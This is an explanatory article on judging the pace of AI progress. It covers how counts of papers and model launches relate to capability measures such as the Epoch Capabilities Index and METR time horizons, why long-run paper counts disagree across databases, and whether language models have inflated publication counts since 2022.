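# Judging the Pace of AI Progress from Publication Rates and Product Launches

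## What the pace of AI progress could mean

Researchers publish very many papers on artificial intelligence (AI), and companies release new AI systems nearly every week. Many people see papers and products arriving faster than anyone can follow and conclude that the technology is also advancing faster. Professional observers share this impression. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), introduces AI as a field "evolving faster than most efforts to measure it", and its first takeaway is that AI capability is accelerating.

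The figures beneath that takeaway measure different things. Industry produced over 90% of the year's notable models, scores on one programming test rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human level within a year, and adoption among organisations reached 88%. None of these figures compares the speed of progress in one period with that in another, which is necessary to show acceleration.

"Pace" can refer to at least four things. Research output is the number of papers that appear in a given period. The launch rate is the number of models or products that companies release to the public in a given period, under some stated rule for what counts. Spread into use is how quickly people and firms adopt AI. Stanford HAI estimated that about 53% of the population adopted generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, within three years. Capability is what AI systems can do, and its pace is how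 quickly that improves.

Most people who hope or fear that AI is speeding up are thinking of its capability. Papers, launches and users are easy to count, so they serve as proxies for capability, which is hard to measure.

### From idea to product

After testing a new method, AI researchers often post the result as a preprint, a paper placed on a public server, usually arXiv, before peer review or without it. In peer review, other specialists read a manuscript for a journal or conference and advise whether to accept it. Because many preprints later appear in a journal or at a conference, the figures for the most recent year in any breakdown by venue are provisional, as Stanford HAI cautions about its own data.

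A company may then use the method to train a model, the AI program itself, and build the model into a product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. Developers can release a model in several ways, including through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model, or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Of the 102 notable models of 2025 in one of Stanford HAI's charts, 47 came out through an API. The chart also has a category for models that their developers never released, so a list of "notable models" can include some that never launched.

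A frontier model is the most capable model available at a given date. Most launches do not produce one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, lists 23 models since early 2023 that set a record, either among "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, or among models that do not work this way. The same list includes more than 150 other releases that did not set a record. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three models and Meta released one, and all four fell short of the record.

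Each link in this chain can speed up while the others do not. Paper counts can rise because more people work in the field, even if the number of usable ideas per year does not. A company can release a product without publishing a paper. Use can spread because prices fall, or lag well behind what the technology can do. Stanford HAI reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, went from 12% to about 66% success on a test of ordinary computer work, while firms' deployment of agents stayed in single digits across nearly all business functions.

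Launches are especially easy to speed up because a company decides how to divide its progress into releases. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, imagines that every other developer gives up and Anthropic holds a much stronger model in reserve. Anthropic could release that model once, on 1 January 2027, or put out a hundred small upgrades that end at the same model on the same day. Lewis is criticizing the practice of ranking models in order and tracking how fast the top rank climbs, which would show a slowdown in the first case and an unprecedented burst in the second. Counting launches has the same defect, since the public ends up with identical capability either way.

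### Growth, doubling time and acceleration

Growth is an increase in a quantity. The growth rate, g, is the increase over a year divided by the amount at the start of the year. Acceleration is an increase in the rate of progress, and whether it has happened depends on how one expresses that rate.

For a quantity that grows by a constant percentage, the doubling time T is the time it takes to become twice as large. After T years the quantity has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power T, so T must satisfy (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives

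doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At a constant 18% a year, a rate that one count of machine-learning papers yields, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.166, or about 4.2 years. A field that starts with 1,000 papers a year would then develop like this:

| Year | Papers in that year | Increase on the year before | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | |
| 1 | 1,180 | 180 | 18% |
| 2 | 1,392 | 212 | 18% |
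| 3 | 1,643 | 251 | 18% |
| 4 | 1,939 | 296 | 18% |
| 5 | 2,288 | 349 | 18% |

The yearly increase nearly doubles between year 1 and year 5 and is close to 800 papers by year 10, even though the growth rate stays the same. Someone who tries to read everything will correctly feel that more papers are added each year. The increase can even get larger while the growth rate falls. If the rate drops to 16% in year 2, for example, the field still adds 189 papers, up from 180 the year before.

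Growth in a count accelerates when the annual growth rate rises, which shortens the doubling time. If the rate rose from 18% to 26%, the doubling time would fall from 4.2 years to 3.0. For papers and launches, a shortening doubling time is the sensible test, because it separates a change in the field from compound growth at a constant rate.

The choice of chart can hide this distinction. On an ordinary scale, equal distances up the page stand for equal amounts, so the series in the table is a curve that steepens every year. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the step from 2,000 to 4,000. The same series is then a straight line, because the logarithm of the count after t years is log(1,000) + t × log(1.18), which rises by the same amount every year. Two readers can therefore correctly describe the same numbers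 as acceleration or as steady growth, depending on the chart they use. A field that adds exactly 180 papers every year makes a straight line on an ordinary scale and a flattening curve on a logarithmic one, since 180 is 18% of 1,000 but only about 10% of the 1,720 papers that the field has reached after four years.

### Comparing papers with launches

Comparing papers per month with launches per month does not show which is moving faster, because neither count reflects the importance of what it includes. A paper counts once whether it contains a small adjustment or a founding idea of the field, and a launch may be a company's flagship or the cheapest of three variants released the same afternoon. Stanford HAI also counts hundreds of thousands of AI publications a year but only around a hundred notable models, so an extra fifty would raise the model count by about half and barely change the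 publication count.

Counting rules also differ. Stanford HAI counts papers using software that sorts a large bibliographic database by topic. For models, it uses a list that Epoch AI staff compile by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. The choice of rule can greatly affect the total. By Stanford HAI's figures, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, held about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025. Counting only projects with at least ten "stars", the site's equivalent of a bookmark, cuts that total by a factor of 27, to 206,880.

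The two GitHub series nonetheless follow a similar growth path, which suggests comparing growth rates. If a counting rule captures the same fraction of the whole every year, that fraction doesn't affect the growth rate. Percentage growth also doesn't depend on whether the unit is papers or models, so one can ask whether launches are growing faster than papers in relative terms. One can also compare the dates at which the two growth rates change and the lag between them. If paper growth picked up two years before launch growth, that would be consistent with research feeding products, but a wave of investment that reached laboratories before product teams would produce the same order.

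All of this depends on the rule for what gets counted staying the same. If a database improves its coverage or a curator loosens the criteria, the share of items counted changes, which distorts the growth rate. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, and Stanford HAI warns that yearly totals may therefore differ between editions of its survey. Small counts are more sensitive to such changes. Four late additions to a list of a hundred models shift that year's growth by about four percentage points, but four late papers have almost no effect on a count of a quarter of a million.

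### Two measures of capability

Counts of papers and launches need checking, and the best checks are two measures of capability. Both start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for each model's capability. One benchmark cannot track progress for long, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many benchmarks, linking them through models tested on more than one. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and the values of C, D and α are those that best fit all the known scores. The index draws on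 41 benchmarks and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these units are arbitrary, only differences between models are meaningful.

The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprinted New York Times article of 2026, describes the procedure. METR hired expert software developers to do tasks such as debugging code or training small AI models, recorded how long they took, and then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. A statistical curve relates the agents' chance of success to the human times. In the form that Lewis gives, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is σ(α(log h − log t)), where h is the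 horizon, so the chance is one half when t equals h. A two-hour horizon thus refers to work that would take a human expert two hours, not how long the model runs. The tasks are confined to programming and AI research.

Papers can be counted in whole units, but nobody has shown that one unit of any capability score always stands for the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius does for temperature. Epoch AI intend the ECI to be linear, so that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that the equal spacing comes from the S-shaped curve that the method assumes, and that a differently shaped curve fits the benchmark data about as well. He grants that swapping the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. His more serious objection is that a propensity to answer benchmark questions may relate unevenly to real capability. For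 example, a pupil who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but the scores don't show that the first pupil is 50% better.

Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. A ranking is enough to show that one model is better than another, but showing that progress sped up requires comparing the size of the latest gain with the size of the one before, which a ranking doesn't provide. Stretching the top of a scale turns a straight line into a steepening curve, and squeezing it turns the line into a flattening one, even though the models' ranking stays the same.

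The same time horizons can imply very different rates of progress, depending on how they are converted into capability. If capability is proportional to the horizon itself, then the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which Lewis puts at 293 and 719 minutes, was a larger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. He finds this absurd and prefers the logarithm of the horizon, which counts each doubling as an equal step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also uses the logarithm, because it makes the trend roughly straight. On this scale, a horizon that doubles every seven months is making steady progress, and acceleration means that the doublings come closer together. The convention is useful because it matches the test for papers and launches, but it does not prove that each doubling is an equal advance in capability.

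A sudden bend in a trend is stronger evidence of a real change in pace than a gradual one, because a smooth change of scale can curve a straight line but can't put a sharp bend in it. A sharp bend could still be a measurement artifact if the benchmarks changed around the same time, an explanation Lewis takes seriously.

Launches also affect how capability is measured, because outsiders can mostly test only what companies have released. The best available score stays flat between record-setting launches, so a graph of it over time looks like a staircase. When companies release more often, the steps become smaller and closer together, and progress can appear to speed up even if the underlying research has not. To guard against this, Epoch AI repeated their analysis with sloping lines between successive records instead of flat steps.

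## Two long-run counts of AI papers and why they disagree

Two research groups have counted AI papers over several decades and offered their counts as a measure of the field's pace. One group found that output rises tenfold about every six years, and the other found that it doubles every ten years. Most of the difference comes from where each group looked for papers.

### Preprints on arXiv, 1993 to 2019

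For *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020), Tang, Li and colleagues downloaded records from the preprint server arXiv in February 2020. The records covered all preprints in eight subject categories, including artificial intelligence, computer vision, robotics and language processing. Removing duplicates left 117,509 preprints from 1993 to 2019. They took authors and citations from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and submission times from arXiv, which records them to the second. From these data they built three indicators.

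The Average Time Interval is the average wait between one preprint and the next. If a year has M preprints with submission times x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_M, then

Average Time Interval = [(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (x_M − x_M₋₁)] / (M − 1)

Innovation Speed is 1 divided by this interval. In 2019 the average interval between 33,396 preprints was 0.262 hours, so the speed was 3.8 preprints an hour. In 1994 the average interval was more than 39 hours. Tang and colleagues conclude that preprints arrived over 148 times faster in 2019.

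The exact timestamps have almost no effect on this result, which would be the same whether the preprints came evenly or in bursts. Every submission time except the first and the last is added once and subtracted once in the sum, which leaves (x_M − x₁) / (M − 1). In a busy year the first preprint arrives in the first hours of January and the last at the very end of December, so the numerator is about 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Dividing 8,760 by 33,395 gives 0.262. Innovation Speed is therefore the year's paper count divided by about 8,760, and "148 times faster" means 148 times as many papers, up from about 225 in 1994.

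The same applies to the figures for new authors. Tang and colleagues counted 46,097 in 2019, or 5.26 an hour, about 175 times the rate of the 1990s. The hourly figure is again a yearly total divided by 8,760. The author count also follows the paper count closely, with 2019 supplying 28% of the preprints in the dataset and 29% of its 157,856 authors. An author is new on the date of their first preprint in the dataset, so a professor with twenty years of journal articles would be counted as entering the field when they first posted to arXiv.

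Update Speed is different because it can't be calculated from the paper count. For a single preprint, it is the number of versions divided by the time between the first and last. In 2019, preprints with at least one update got a new version about every 41 days, and about a third of all that year's preprints were updated at least twice. The formula for a whole year adds neighbouring preprints in pairs, so it counts almost every preprint twice, and it divides by the number of versions rather than the number of gaps between them. These two effects cancel out for a preprint with two versions, but with more versions the formula overstates the wait. Tang and colleagues treat revision as a sign of trial and error, which they consider essential to innovation. Frequent revision could equally mean that authors post their drafts earlier. The study found little sign that frequent revision helps authors,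 and the researchers end by advising them to care more about quality than speed.

They also measured how long a preprint waits for its first citation. The average was around 1.5 years for preprints from 2000–2007 and about one year for 2008–2013. By 2019 it was 0.22 years for preprints that a journal or conference also published and 0.12 years for the others, which their summary rounds to 0.2 years. Ideas may well spread faster than they did, but the wait also shortens when a field publishes more papers that could cite earlier ones, and when authors post preprints, which make their citations visible without waiting for a journal. The latest years also look faster than they were because the average includes only preprints that had already been cited, which leaves out those from late 2019 whose first citation had not yet come.

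Tang and colleagues did find one slowdown. They divide the history of AI on arXiv into four stages and name the last, 2014–2019, after deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In that stage, growth in the most-cited 20% of preprints began to slow in every subfield except deep learning. Effort may have moved into deep learning from other subfields. The slowdown may also have appeared because newer preprints had less time to gather citations. A preprint from 2018 had only a year or two to reach the top 20%.

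The high-impact group can't show whether quality kept up with quantity, because it is by definition a fifth of all preprints and so grows with the total. The average wait for a high-impact preprint fell at least 160-fold, from 67 days in 1994 to less than 10 hours from 2015, which is about what the growth of the total would produce.

This study's data end in 2019, before the current generation of language models, so it is now a historical record. Tang and colleagues ask readers to apply the findings only to the dataset they used. They mention that databases differ in coverage and that some conferences discouraged authors from posting to arXiv before review.

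### Five decades of indexed papers

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, counted AI papers and patents going back to about 1970. For papers, they counted everything filed under "artificial intelligence" in Web of Science, a database of selected journals, conference proceedings and books. For patents, they searched Espacenet, the European Patent Office's database. Over the whole period, papers and patents both doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two.

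They also built a measure of results, the Aggregate State of the Art in ML Index (ML stands for machine learning). Like the ECI, it combines many benchmarks, in this case 8,858 pairings of a task with a dataset from Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. For each day, they calculate the percentage by which each new record beat the old one and average these percentages, giving more weight to benchmarks with more entries. They multiply the average by the number of benchmarks that improved that day, relative to the number that joined the collection over the past year. The index grows by the resulting percentage, compounding daily like a stock-market index. It doubles roughly every 2.5 to 3 years.

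This index partly depends on the amount of research activity because it combines how much the records improve with how often they are broken. It can rise faster when more teams work on the same benchmarks, even if the individual gains are no larger.

Douglas and Verstyuk then try to explain why computing doubles five times in the period in which papers double once. Their argument has five steps:

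1. They estimate the stock of computing power in the United States. For each year they divide spending on computers by the price of computing power, add the result to the existing stock and subtract depreciation. Nearly all the growth comes from falling prices. They assume that AI research receives a constant share of this stock.
2. They estimate the number of researchers from census counts of computer systems analysts and computer scientists. This group is much larger than the AI field, but that does no harm if AI researchers are a constant fraction of it.
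3. They connect inputs to output with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics: Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α). Y is output, K is computing, L is the number of researchers, and A stands for productivity and everything else. The exponent α says how strongly output responds to computing.
4. They find α in payroll data. In a competitive market, the formula implies that capital earns a share α of an industry's income and workers earn the rest. In American research and development services in 2017, employees received about 80% of the value that the industry added, so α is about 0.2.
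5. They let computing double. Output then rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. Five doublings of computing, which take ten years, multiply output by (2^0.2)^5, which is exactly 2.

This argument is attractive because α comes from payrolls and was not adjusted to fit the paper counts. As a cross-check, Douglas and Verstyuk point to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing used to train it. The exponents in these laws are mostly between 0.05 and 0.15, not far from 0.2. They concede that the two numbers need not agree, since a scaling law describes one kind of model on one task, while the production function describes a whole field.

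The last step, however, works only if changes in the number of researchers and their productivity together add nothing to output growth. Computing that doubles every two years contributes about 7% a year to output when α is 0.2, which is already the entire growth of the paper count. If the number of researchers also grew by 3% a year, papers would double in about 7.5 years. In Douglas and Verstyuk's data, employment in these occupations grew faster than employment in general, though much more slowly after 2000. To keep the ratio at five to one, productivity would have to fall by just enough to offset the growth in researchers.

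α also matters a great deal. For the whole American economy it is about 0.45, and at that value computing alone would double output every 4.4 years.

When Douglas and Verstyuk put the historical numbers of researchers into the full formula, it accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of the paper count. This is weaker support than it sounds, because two quantities that both rise steadily for fifty years will usually fit each other well, and the comparison has only 26 data points, one per decade before 2000 and one per year afterwards. The errors also follow a pattern. Paper counts are mostly above the prediction in the early decades and mostly below it in the last one, so output grew more slowly than the inputs implied.

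The assumption that AI's share of computing is constant is probably wrong for recent years. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, had revenue equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Douglas and Verstyuk note that allowing for this would bring the formula closer to the benchmark index. It would not bring the formula closer to the number of papers, which already falls short of the prediction.

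Their ten-year figure is also an average over an uneven period. Patents have grown about as fast as the benchmark index since 2012.

### The two counts on one scale

Annual growth rates make the two counts easier to compare. If a count grows tenfold in six years, then (1 + g)^6 = 10, so it grows 47% a year and doubles every 1.8 years. A count that doubles every ten years grows 7.2% a year. Over 25 years, a field's paper count would grow almost 15,000-fold at the first rate and less than sixfold at the second.

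The conversion shows that the arXiv figures are inconsistent. A 148-fold increase from 1994 to 2019 is only 22% a year, a doubling every 3.5 years. If the roughly 225 preprints of 1994 had grown tenfold every six years, there would have been more than three million in 2019, so the tenfold figure can only describe a faster stretch within that period. Tang and colleagues also write that arXiv received fewer than 30 AI preprints a year about 25 years earlier, which doesn't fit a wait of 39 hours between preprints. When the early numbers are this small, the choice of starting year can change the result greatly. For instance, they report that deep-learning preprints became over 1,064 times more frequent, but from a base of about nine in 1994.

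Other counts of arXiv papers support a fast growth rate for the later years. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022) estimates that the monthly number of AI papers doubles roughly every 23 months, which is growth of 44% a year. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) reports 5,478 AI papers on arXiv in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, which is growth of 45% a year.

The 2021 report contains several other counts, which grow at very different rates. In Scopus, a commercial database of peer-reviewed work, AI publications grew nearly twelvefold between 2000 and 2019. In Microsoft Academic Graph, another large database, AI journal papers multiplied by 5.4 between 2000 and 2020. Conference papers in the same database quadrupled between 2000 and 2019, but almost all of that growth came before 2010. From 2010 to 2019 they grew by only 9%, or about 1% a year.

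For its latest edition, Stanford HAI used OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications. A program called the CSO Classifier reads each paper's title and abstract and sorts it into a scheme of about 15,000 computer-science topics, partly by exact matches and partly by similarity of meaning. The count covers publications in English and runs to 2024. It rises from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, or 8.8% a year, and AI now makes up 40.9% of all computer-science publications in the database. Growth in the last year was 6.3%. (How much language models have contributed to writing the most recent papers is a separate question.)

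| Count | What it includes | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, "tenfold every six years" | arXiv, eight categories | Within 1993–2019 | 47% | 1.8 years |
| Tang and colleagues, first and last year | arXiv, eight categories | 1994–2019 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition | arXiv, seven categories | 2015–2020 | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition | Scopus, peer-reviewed work | 2000–2019 | 14% | 5.3 years |
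| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition | Microsoft Academic Graph, journals | 2000–2020 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition | Microsoft Academic Graph, conferences | 2000–2019 | 7.6% | 9.5 years |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | OpenAlex, all publication types | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | Web of Science category | About 1970–2022 | 7.2% | 10 years |

The counts also differ on whether growth accelerated. On arXiv, the doubling time fell from an average of 3.5 years since 1994 to less than two years in the late 2010s, so growth accelerated by the usual test. Douglas and Verstyuk describe roughly constant growth over five decades. In OpenAlex, growth in the latest year was slower than the average since 2013.

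### Why the rates differ

The counts cover different periods, which explains part of the gap. Douglas and Verstyuk average over five decades, including the years of scarce funding known as "AI winters", while the fastest arXiv rates come from the 2010s. But the period cannot be the main reason, because the counts also differ for the same years. AI papers on arXiv grew by 45% a year from 2015 to 2020, while OpenAlex shows growth of less than 9% a year over a period that includes those years.

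The definition of an AI paper matters more. *Exploring user needs in relation to algorithmically constructed classifications of publications* (2022) reviews 18 earlier counts of AI research. Some counted everything in selected journals, some searched for the single phrase "artificial intelligence", and others used long lists of keywords. One long list included "big data" and "information retrieval", which an AI expert and the reviewer considered too general. Searching for the single phrase is too narrow because it misses papers that mention only the method they use.

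Researchers who use arXiv count whole categories instead of searching for keywords, but they disagree about which categories to include. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) uses four categories in one of its checks and leaves out computer vision, which made up nearly a third of the AI papers in Stanford HAI's arXiv count for 2020. The choice of categories also affects the growth rate. Between 2015 and 2020, the total in Stanford HAI's count grew 6.3-fold, or 45% a year, while the main machine-learning category grew tenfold, or 58% a year.

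Two groups can use the same database and still count different things. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) also draws on OpenAlex, but follows the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which counts a paper on vision, speech or language only if the database also labels it as AI or machine learning. This rule can make the count rise even when researchers publish the same number of papers every year. If vision researchers gradually replace hand-written rules with neural networks, for example, more of their papers will be labelled as machine learning.

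Counts also differ in the languages they cover. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents a 2015–2023 series from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that includes publications in English and Chinese, as well as theses and books. Stanford HAI's English-only count must miss part of China's output, and its growth rate will be inaccurate if that part grows faster or slower than the rest.

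The database separates the counts more cleanly than any of these choices. In the table, every count from the 2010s that uses arXiv doubles in about two years, while every count that uses a general index takes more than five years to double. This is probably because AI researchers changed where they put their papers.

The number of AI papers on arXiv equals the number that researchers write multiplied by the share that they post there. At 63 of the most selective computer-science conferences, 1% of the papers from 2007 had a copy on arXiv, compared with 23% of those from 2017. That 23-fold rise averages 37% a year, so a count of those conferences' papers on arXiv would have grown that fast even if the conferences had accepted the same number of papers every year.

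This is roughly the amount needed to reconcile the counts. If AI research grew by 8.8% a year, as it does in OpenAlex, the share on arXiv would have to grow by about 33% a year to produce the 45% that Stanford HAI found there. That share had room to grow, since *Is preprint the future of science?* (2021) found that about 95% of computer-science papers were not preprints. The general popularity of arXiv explains less of the difference. According to *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021), submissions across all subjects doubled every six years up to 2018, or 12% a year, and physicists and mathematicians had adopted the server long before.

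The move to arXiv probably doesn't explain everything, though. The conference figures cover all of computer science, and machine learning moved earlier than most of it. By 2017 more than 60% of the papers at machine learning's selective conferences were on arXiv, so that share could not have doubled after that. Between 2015 and 2020 the arXiv count grew by a factor of 6.3, while five years of 8.8% annual growth would multiply the literature by only 1.5. If increased posting alone explained the remaining factor of 4.2, at most 24% of AI papers could have been on arXiv in 2015. This is possible for the literature as a whole, but hard to believe for machine learning. More likely, machine learning itself grew quickly while older branches of AI, which a broad classifier also counts, grew slowly.

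The general indexes have biases in the other direction. Web of Science covers only selected journals and proceedings. It assigns categories to whole publications rather than individual papers, so a paper that uses AI to read X-rays may appear under radiology. Journals and conferences, unlike preprint servers, also limit how many papers they accept. The indexes also change over time. Stanford HAI warned in 2021 that its Scopus figures came from an entirely new set of publications, so they did not match those in earlier editions.

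### From papers to progress

A long-run count of papers indicates the size of the field. By Stanford HAI's rule, English-language AI research was about 2.5 times as large in 2024 as in 2013. The count also largely reflects the number of researchers, because papers and people rise together. In Tang and colleagues' data, the rate of new authors grew 175-fold over 25 years while the rate of preprints grew 148-fold, so the number of new authors per preprint hardly changed.

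Even conclusions about inputs depend on the database. Douglas and Verstyuk set out to explain why computing doubled five times for each doubling of papers, a ratio that comes from Web of Science. The ratio would be about four to one with OpenAlex and less than three to one with Scopus. On arXiv in the 2010s, papers doubled slightly faster than computing did. With α at 0.2, the production function could produce that result only if the number of researchers or their productivity had also grown rapidly.

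Progress is the number of papers multiplied by their yield, the amount that an average paper adds, so anyone who treats a paper count as a measure of progress is assuming that the yield stays constant. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022) gives reason to doubt this, arguing that dramatic growth in publications need not mean an equal expansion of knowledge. In Microsoft Academic Graph, the number of papers grows exponentially, while the number of distinct research fields grows only a little faster than linearly. Citations give some support to a constant yield, since about 70% of AI preprints from each year between 1993 and 2017 were cited within three years, but a growing field also has more authors looking for something to cite.

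One could try to calculate the yield per paper from Douglas and Verstyuk's benchmark index, ignoring that the index partly reflects activity. The index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, which means it grows by 26% to 32% a year. If papers grow by 7.2% a year, as in Web of Science, the average paper contributes about 18% to 23% more each year. If they grow by 47%, the faster arXiv rate, it contributes about 10% to 14% less. Both calculations use the same benchmark results, so whether AI research appears to be becoming more or less productive depends on the database used to count papers.

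## Paper counts since language models began writing papers

When OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers gained a tool that could draft their prose and, before long, write their code. Until then, paper counts tracked human effort fairly well because every paper took somebody weeks or months of work. If a program does much of the writing, the count can rise while the numbers of researchers and ideas stay the same. People count AI papers because research leads to better AI, but improvements in AI now also increase the number of papers, in physics and mathematics as well as in computer science.

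Publication showed little sign of speeding up until the spring of 2026, and one early alarm came from a counting mistake. Since about May 2026, submissions to arXiv have risen steeply.

### Growth rates up to the spring of 2026

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, asked whether AI had caused a surge in research papers. The number of papers was rising long before AI could write, so he compared the annual growth rate of new papers from 2022 to 2024 with the rate from 2024 to 2026. The doubling times below are calculated from his rates.

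| Outlet | Growth per year, 2022–2024 | Growth per year, 2024–2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% | 4.2 years in both periods |
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% | 5.3 years, then 4.0 |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% | 8.0 years, then 5.3 |
| National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) | 5% | 9% | 14.2 years, then 8.0 |

Machine learning, where he would have expected the biggest jump, did not change. The same arXiv category grew by 58% a year between 2015 and 2020, partly because researchers were moving to the server, so its fastest growth came before language models could help anyone write. The other three outlets did accelerate by the usual test, since their doubling times shortened, though 19% a year is far from overwhelming. Newcomers with a chatbot can't have caused the increase at NBER, because only the bureau's affiliates can post there.

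Goldsmith-Pinkham found the clearest acceleration at SSRN, a large repository for the social sciences, where growth went from about 5% to about 10% a year. Unlike the other percentages, these describe the growth of the whole accumulated collection, because SSRN's data is hard to get and he had to take the site's own totals from old copies of its web pages. Since the collection was also getting larger, a doubled growth rate means that the number of new papers per year at least doubled, a far bigger change than any in the table. He trusts the SSRN figure least, because he had only a handful of snapshots.

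Submissions to the American Economic Association's journals have risen recently, but submissions to its flagship journal were still below their 2018 peak in 2025. The association had raised the submission fee for non-members from $200 to $300, which may have offset any increase due to language models.

The earlier period is a poor baseline for growth before language models because ChatGPT appeared in its first year. If the tools had raised growth at once and by the same amount ever since, the two rates would be equal and the comparison would miss the effect. It can detect any further increase caused by the more capable models of 2024 to 2026, and in machine learning there was none by the time he wrote.

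### Output per author and per paper

In June, Brand (2026) extended the question to all of arXiv in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, using the records of nearly every paper from the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000. One large category, cs.AI (artificial intelligence), stood out because its number of papers had more than quadrupled in recent years, while most other sections had sped up a little or not at all.

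Goldsmith-Pinkham counted papers in the machine-learning section, which is separate from cs.AI. Both sections are full of AI research, but their counts lead to opposite conclusions. Authors choose the section for their papers, so some of the growth in cs.AI may come from work that would once have gone elsewhere. Much of the growth reflects a change in research topics. More than 40% of the computer-science papers in Brand's sample mention language models or a related phrase. He suggests that the biggest effect of language models on open science so far may be more research about language models.

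He then asked whether individual researchers produce more. Among all authors with at least one paper in a given year, papers per author grew smoothly, with no bend after 2022. Among those who had already posted on arXiv before 2020, output rose sharply when he gave each author full credit for every paper, but it was lower and nearly flat when he divided the credit for each paper among its authors.

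A small example shows how both can be true. Five researchers each write one paper a year alone. The next year they again write five papers in total, but put all five names on each. By the first method, each researcher's output has risen from one paper to five, while by the second it is still one. The researchers Brand studied were joining larger teams, so the rise in the first line mostly reflects team growth rather than a productivity gain from AI.

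A language model might also improve the paper itself, so Brand checked the contents:

- Links to code have become more common, especially in computer science and the natural sciences, but the trend did not change after ChatGPT's launch. He searched for the names of code-hosting sites, which also picks up links to other people's code.
- The number of theorems and similar formal results per paper stayed flat, both in total and per 10,000 words.
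- Errors in proofs did not become rarer. Brand had an AI model, GPT-5.4, review 4,800 proofs, and if anything the error rate was higher in 2025 than before.

The last test is useful even though an AI reviewer makes mistakes, because Brand did not need to know the true number of errors. He wanted to know whether mathematicians were checking their proofs with a language model before posting them. If they were, the errors such a model can catch should have become scarce. Some of the errors he found were simple slips in algebra. Many authors had evidently not taken up even the easiest use of the tools by 2025, so a jump could still come once they do.

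### Counting papers by the wrong date

In theoretical physics, a count of papers showed a surge that had not happened. In February 2026 Woit, in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, a post on his physics and mathematics blog, searched arXiv for papers in hep-th, its section for high-energy physics theory. He expected AI agents to begin mass-producing mediocre papers there. The search found 780 papers for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025, which seemed to confirm his expectation.

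A reader, Jerry Ling, pointed out that Woit's search had used the date of each paper's most recent version. For *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Chang had an AI coding assistant repeat the search, and the results were within two papers of Woit's figures. When Chang switched to the original submission date, the doubling largely disappeared. Woit corrected his post with figures of his own.

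| Period | By most recent version | Change | By original submission | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 780 to 1,192 | +53% | 815 to 855 | +5% |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 659 to 1,137 | +73% | 544 to 617 | +13% |
| First half of February, 2025 to 2026 | 333 to 581 | +74% | 276 to 311 | +13% |

The error arises because authors can revise their arXiv papers, and the default search files each paper only under the date of its latest version. Suppose physicists post exactly 100 new papers every month and revise each one six months later. Someone who searches at the end of July finds 200 papers for July, 100 of them new and 100 first posted in January and just revised. The search finds only 100 for January, because January's own papers have moved to July, leaving only the revised papers from the previous July. Each month from February to July appears to have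 twice as many papers as January or any earlier month, although the number of new papers was the same every month.

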